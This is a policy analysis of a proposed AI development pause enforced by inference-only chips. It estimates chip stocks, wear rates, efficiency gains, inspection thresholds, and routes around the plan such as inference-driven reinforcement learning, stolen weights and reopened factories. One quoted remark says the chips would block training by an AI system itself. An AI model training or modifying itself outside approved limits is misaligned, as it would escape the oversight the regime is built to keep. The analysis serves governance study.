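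Fixing the weights in hardware removes the need to fetch them from memory, which is much of the work of generating text. In one design described in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), the layout of the metal wires encodes the weights. A chip with fixed weights must still store and move the intermediate results for each conversation, which grow with the conversation's length. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that, in one experimental type of superconducting circuit, programmable weights need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as fixed ones, plus memory to hold them. That ratio may not apply to ordinary silicon.

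Few customers now want a chip that can run only one model, because developers replace their best models every few months. The Berkeley researchers expect a pause to make such chips more attractive. A customer could then use one for years, but might have to replace it if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. A small writable memory for corrections would avoid the need for a new chip, but it would also let people modify the model's behaviour.

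### The changeover and one more year of training chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and estimates it would take one to four years to develop. Replacing the chips already in use would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) allows 1.5 to 4 years to research a related technology, chips with built-in governance mechanisms, and another four years for enough owners to adopt them. On that timetable, the new chips would become widespread 5.5 to 8 years into a ten-year pause.

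Governments would have to decide what factories make until the inference-only designs are ready. If they stopped production of training-capable chips at once, customers might get no new AI chips for a year or more. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) says chip production already limits the growth of AI computing. If governments let production continue, the stock of training-capable chips they wanted to eliminate would keep growing.

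As in a one-year pause with unrestricted production, one more year would add 18 million H100e to the baseline stock if output stayed constant (1.9 times the baseline in total), or 29 million if output grew 2.5-fold (2.5 times). Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a New York Times forecast that the number of AI chips will double about every nine months, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. A year starting at the end of 2026 would add a projected 45 million H100e with constant output, or 74 million with growing output.

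Retirements would take years to undo that year's growth. If owners lose 10% of their chips annually, a stock that has grown 1.9-fold takes six years to shrink back to its earlier size, and one that has grown 2.5-fold takes almost nine. At a 25% annual loss, the times are about two and three years. Halting production of training-capable chips quickly therefore matters a great deal if old chips last a long time. A four-year changeover with constant output would be far worse, leaving the world with 92 million H100e before subtracting retirements.

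### How fast the old chips would disappear

Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, which reflects both chips that break and chips retired because a newer one does the work more cheaply. When nobody can buy a new training-capable chip, only breakage is certain to continue.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 in 2024 gives a rough idea of how often chips break. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the company traced 220 interruptions to faulty chips or their memory, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Permanent losses were probably lower, because some of those chips could return to service after a restart or repair. Companies assume shorter lives in their accounts than that failure rate would suggest. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had cut the period for some equipment from six years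 to five. Google said late that year that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used.

In the table, the stock starts at the baseline and production of training-capable chips stops on the first day. The last column shows how much less capable the first run after ten years would be if it used the same share of the stock and the same methods as before. Stock ratios are in brackets.

| Yearly loss | Average chip life (years) | Stock after five years (million H100e) | Stock after ten years (million H100e) | Change in capability after ten years (months) |
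|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 11.8 (0.59) | 7.0 (0.35) | −3.9 |
| 15% | 6.2 | 8.9 (0.44) | 3.9 (0.20) | −6.0 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 4.7 (0.24) | 1.1 (0.06) | −10.5 |

So the larger stock would no longer produce a jump. But even 1.1 million H100e is more than four times the fleet in the example run, and 7 million is 28 times that fleet, so wear alone would not prevent another frontier run within ten years.

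*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware rules can work without covering old chips, because the uncovered share shrinks as new chips arrive. Here, that share is a poor measure of the remaining training capacity. Suppose factories make 18 million inference-only H100e a year from the third year on, and owners lose 10% of all chips each year. After ten years, training-capable chips are only 7% of the total but still amount to the same 7 million H100e.

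The Berkeley researchers would phase out the old chips deliberately rather than wait for them to wear out. Once the new designs were in full production, factories would need about 13 months at baseline output to make 20 million H100e of replacements. The replacements would cost $100 billion to $140 billion at the price per H100e of Google's TPUv7 or the lowest price assumed for Rubin. A mandatory exchange could therefore finish much sooner than natural retirement if governments were willing to divert slightly more than a year's chip production from customers who wanted more capacity.

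### Efficiency gains and the length of the pause

Better training methods make each remaining chip more useful. If owners lose a fraction d of their chips each year and methods become e times as efficient, training capacity changes as follows:

**capacity after t years ÷ starting capacity = ((1 − d) × e)^t**

Capacity falls only if e is below 1 / (1 − d), which is 1.11 for a 10% loss and 1.33 for a 25% loss. The table shows the result after ten years.

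| Yearly gain in efficiency | Capacity with a 10% yearly loss | Capacity with a 25% yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 1.1-fold | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 1.3-fold | 4.8 | 0.78 |
| 1.5-fold | 20 | 3.2 |
| 2-fold | 357 | 58 |

If gains are only 1.3-fold a year, the 35% of chips left after a decade provide almost five times the original capacity. By the conversion used earlier, that increase equals about six months of recent frontier progress, which is modest for a decade. If gains are twofold a year, the increase is very large even if chips wear out quickly. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate for recent years is 3.5-fold a year.

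Inspectors could still stop a training run that they noticed, so total capacity does not determine how long a pause can last. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing a paper on verification, suggests that any such policy has a breakdown point, at which a dangerous run needs too few chips for governments to find. Fithian argues that a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would be hard to hide today, comparing it to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection instead of the *Mona Lisa*.

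Suppose an evader wants to train a model with five times the compute of the example run. Today that would take 1.25 million H100e for 150 days, and the number of chips needed falls by a factor of e each year. The table estimates the years until the breakdown point, when that number drops below the smallest fleet that inspectors can reliably find.

| Smallest fleet inspectors can find (H100e) | 1.3-fold gains (years) | 2-fold gains (years) | 3.5-fold gains (years) | Fastest yearly gain that allows a ten-year pause |
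|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 7 | 4 | 1.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 27 | 10 | 6 | 2.0-fold |
| 16 | 43 | 16 | 9 | 3.1-fold |

These figures are consistent with the researchers' statement that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on gains in training efficiency. A pause that long would require either much slower progress in methods than in recent years or inspectors who can find very small clusters. Even with the threshold in MIRI's draft, used in the last row, the pause falls slightly short of ten years at 3.5-fold gains. An evader could also train for two years instead of five months, which takes about a fifth of the chips and, at twofold gains, brings each date forward by more than two years.

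Fithian suggests that inspectors could find small fleets through purchase and tax records, since a business that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to reduce its tax. At the prices assumed for Rubin, $10 million buys about 1,000 to 1,500 H100e, which is near the middle row. But smugglers have brought an estimated 660,000 H100e into China, and their buyers had strong reason to avoid leaving records. The article for Mint concedes that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough enough census of existing chips.

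Progress in methods would probably slow if large experiments stopped and the stock of training chips shrank, though nobody knows by how much. About half of the improvements on Barnett's list would have been possible with eight H100s, and the scientific preserves would allow larger experiments. The preserves would therefore shorten the pause if their results were published and improved training in general. Other proposals restrict the research directly. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that limits work on general capabilities and on distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay, proposes a pause that would ideally halt scaling, the production of training hardware and major algorithmic improvements together.

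Having fewer training chips would still slow a secret project. Gan examines a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040 while computing power keeps growing. Each year, a secret project would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, even if both governments complied. A hardwired pause would reverse the hardware trend by shrinking the stock of training chips. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, a project that needs 18 months with today's chips would need 30 months with 35% of them and more than six years with 6%. If methods also improved 1.3-fold a year, those times would fall to about 8 and 20 months, provided more efficient chips sped up research as much as additional ones.

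### Using inference chips for training

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way around the plan, because the model learns from many attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference. An evader could generate them on inference-only chips and save the scarce training-capable chips for updating the weights.

Suppose the model's writing takes 80% of the computation in a training run. An evader with 100,000 training-capable chips would normally use 80,000 for writing. If inference-only chips did that work instead, all 100,000 could be used to adjust the model, and the run could be five times as large. This would offset a loss of training-capable chips equal to writing's share of the computation, whether that share is 65% or 94%. Inference-only chips would not help with pretraining, in which the model learns from existing text.

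The objection is strong against a chip that is merely inefficient at training, because such a chip could load the new weights after every adjustment. It is much weaker against a chip with fixed weights, which would keep producing attempts from the original model. Those attempts become less useful as the model in training diverges from the original. A lock that accepts only approved weights would have the same effect as long as it held. Holliday told Nautilus that the chips could be limited to approved models, and that the design would block training by an AI system as well as by people. Answering the objection therefore depends on requiring chips that run only approved models, which would exclude most inference chips now on sale.

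Inference can also raise capability without any training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference is becoming central to AI progress, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that rules aimed only at training will cover less and less of what matters. An approved model could reason for longer about each problem, or thousands of copies of it could work on better training methods. Those copies would speed up the efficiency gains that determine the length of the pause, and factories would add more chips to run them every year.

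*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats control over training, inference and post-training (the further training of a finished model) as separate abilities that governments may need. If a dangerous model already exists, limiting the training of new ones would not stop people from using it, so which models are approved would matter as much as the chip design. Someone could also steal a frontier model's weights and modify them on old chips, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND that found no AI laboratory close to the security needed against the most capable states.

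### Factories that could switch back

Inference-only chips need the same advanced factories, packaging and memory as training-capable ones. A hardwired pause would keep those plants open and their workers employed, so a government that abandoned the agreement could return to an old training design without building new plants. It takes about 16 weeks to get from making a logic die to shipping the chip, so the first new training chips could arrive within months.

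At baseline output, factories would then make 250,000 H100e, the size of the fleet in the example run, every five days. If 10% of training-capable chips had been lost each year for ten years, 7 million H100e would remain, and factories would make that many more in less than five months. With losses of 25% a year, 1.1 million would remain, and factories would match that in under four weeks. After a year of production, the stock would be 25 million H100e in the first case and 19 million in the second, close to where it began. The shortage of training chips would delay a jump by about a year if the whole industry switched back, or longer if only one country did.

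The researchers reply that the supply chain can be controlled. ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, ships each one in 20 trucks and three cargo planes and depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Fithian thinks it would be very hard for the United States or China to build a separate supply chain in secret, and that other countries could considerably slow a government that did so openly. The researchers also compare the agreement to a repeated game, in which a government that cheats gains an immediate advantage but loses the benefits of future cooperation. They accept that governments would have to monitor factories strictly. These measures would make a switch visible and harmful to the government that made it, but machines already installed in a country that left the agreement could keep running until they needed foreign parts or servicing.

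A more radical approach would dismantle existing AI chips at the start of the pause. This would remove the registered and monitored chips, and with them most of the capacity that could be used for reinforcement learning or to run stolen weights, but hidden chips would remain. Existing AI services would also largely stop until inference-only chips arrived, possibly years later. If the factories survived, they could replace 20 million H100e in about 13 months at baseline output, so scrapping the chips would add little delay if the pause collapsed, unless governments dismantled the factories too.
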